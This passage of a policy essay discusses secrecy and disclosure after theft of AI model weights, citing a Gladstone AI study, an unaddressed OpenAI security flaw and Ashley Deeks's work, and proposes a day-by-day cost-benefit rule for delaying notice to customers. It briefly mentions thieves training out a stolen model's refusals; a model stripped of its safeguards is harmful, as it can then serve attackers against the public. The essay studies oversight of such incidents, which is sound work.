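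An older example comes closer to a hidden theft. In April 2025 TIME reported on a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The brothers said they had learned from national security officials and data-centre operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. The article did not name the company or specify what the attackers took, so it is weak evidence that weights were stolen. It also does not show that the facts were classified, because the company could have had its own reasons for silence.

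Other data-centre operators could learn from the story that such an attack had worked, but not which defence had failed or how to protect themselves. If two consultants could learn about the theft, somebody could probably have written an anonymous account of the method for them.

The same study offers some support for the claim that hidden failures persist. A former OpenAI researcher told the authors about two flaws that could have let a state steal model weights, one of which went unaddressed for months after somebody raised it on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI told TIME that the claims seemed outdated. The claims come from one unnamed person, but by that account the company knew about its own flaw, so secrecy from outsiders was not the only problem.

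### Deeks's "double black box"

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, describes national-security agencies and AI models as two black boxes. The agencies work behind classification, and even a model's makers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. When an agency uses AI, Congress, the courts and the public find it even harder to check whether its decisions are lawful, competent and justified.

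If a model is stolen, the agency can't be sure what the thieves could do with it after training out its refusals, so any estimate of the damage is partly a guess. Outsiders can't check the estimate because it is classified. Deeks argued in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that technology companies can stand in for the public by checking secret government programmes from inside. The developer in the example case is badly placed to do that, since the agency controls what the developer's staff may repeat and could give the next contract to a competitor.

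One reply is that investigators can understand the theft without understanding the model. Somebody exploited a bug in ordinary software, and an engineer can explain how from the code and the logs. Inspectors general and the congressional committees can read that explanation in secret, and they have long experience with security failures. This reply works well for the cause of the theft but less well for its consequences, which depend on what the model can do. The reply also assumes that somebody tells the committees. Congress heard about the Tennessee spill because the regulator had to report serious incidents every year.

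Deeks has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest national-security uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which the president must approve and report to the intelligence committees. Congress could impose a similar reporting duty for stolen models. The committees could not warn the 40 customers, but they would know about the theft and could ask the agency why it had not warned them.

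### A rule for how long to wait

Chamberlain was most concerned with the harm that secrecy was doing, and the appeal judges with the harm that ending it would do. Officials deciding how long to withhold a fact need to compare the two. Let *c* be the harm that people suffer each day because they don't know the fact, and let *D(t)* be the harm that releasing it on day *t* would cause. Waiting one more day costs the unwarned *c*, and reduces the harm of release from *D(t)* to *D(t + 1)*. Another day's delay is therefore worthwhile if:

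*D(t) − D(t + 1) > c*

The left side is what the investigation gains from another day of waiting. It includes only harm that waiting reduces. If releasing a fact would do as much damage next month as today, that damage may be a reason never to release it, but it is not a reason to wait a month.

Officials should apply the rule to each fact separately. The first example is the notice about the flaw, with invented numbers. Ten customers run the software themselves. Each has a 1% chance per day of an attack that the notice would have prevented, and an attack would cost $20 million. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 10 × 0.01 × $20 million, or $2 million, per day. Suppose that watching unsuspecting thieves is worth $6 million to the agency on the first day, and half as much on each later day. If the thieves already know they have been noticed, watching them is worth nothing.

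| Day of waiting | Cost to the ten customers | Gain if the thieves certainly don't know | Gain if there is a 50% chance that they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.75 million |

The agency should hold the notice for two days if it is certain that the thieves don't know, and for one day if there is a 50% chance that they do. Taking the full 30 days that the rules allow for deciding whether to classify the engineers' report would cost the customers an expected $60 million, for a gain of less than $12 million. If only two customers were exposed, the daily cost would be $0.4 million and the agency could justify holding the notice for four days. If 100 were exposed, the daily cost would be $20 million and the agency should send the notice at once.

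The theft is different, because customers can do less with the news and the source may be in danger for longer. Suppose not knowing about the theft costs the 40 customers a total of $100,000 a day from the notice on 8 January until the last of them moves to a new version on 31 March, or $8.2 million over 82 days. If disclosing the theft at any time in that period would cost the agency a source worth $40 million, the agency should not tell the customers. Their loss would have to be nearly five times as large, about $490,000 a day, to equal the value of the source.

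The day-by-day comparison can mislead officials when the gain from secrecy arrives all at once. If the FBI expects to arrest the thieves on the tenth day, the first nine days may bring no gain, and an official who looked only one day ahead would release the fact immediately. He should instead compare the harm done over the whole wait with the value of the arrest. But an agency can abuse this rule by always claiming that an arrest is a few days away. At each of Chamberlain's hearings before the one in spring 2024, the ministry relied on its expectation that the need for secrecy would end within weeks or a few months.

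An official's claim that disclosure should wait would be easier to check if the delay had a fixed end date. The official should state what the delay is for and when it ends, and someone with no responsibility for the system should approve any extension. That person needs information from both sides, because the developer knows how many servers are still exposed and the agency knows what it hopes to gain by waiting, though each has reason to exaggerate. The developer can at least send an updated count of exposed servers every day without knowing anything about the investigation.

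Some harms are hard to include in the calculation. Few people would accept a price on an informer's life, so if disclosure would probably get somebody killed, officials should compare the lives at risk from disclosure with those at risk from secrecy, as the British judges did. Officials may also be tempted to ignore the losses of foreign customers, who run the same software and face the same thieves.

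A moderate delay barely reduces the benefit of learning from the failure. Other developers could still use an account of the theft a year later, once the source was safe, but it would be of little use to them after 52 years, which is how long the B-29 papers stayed secret.
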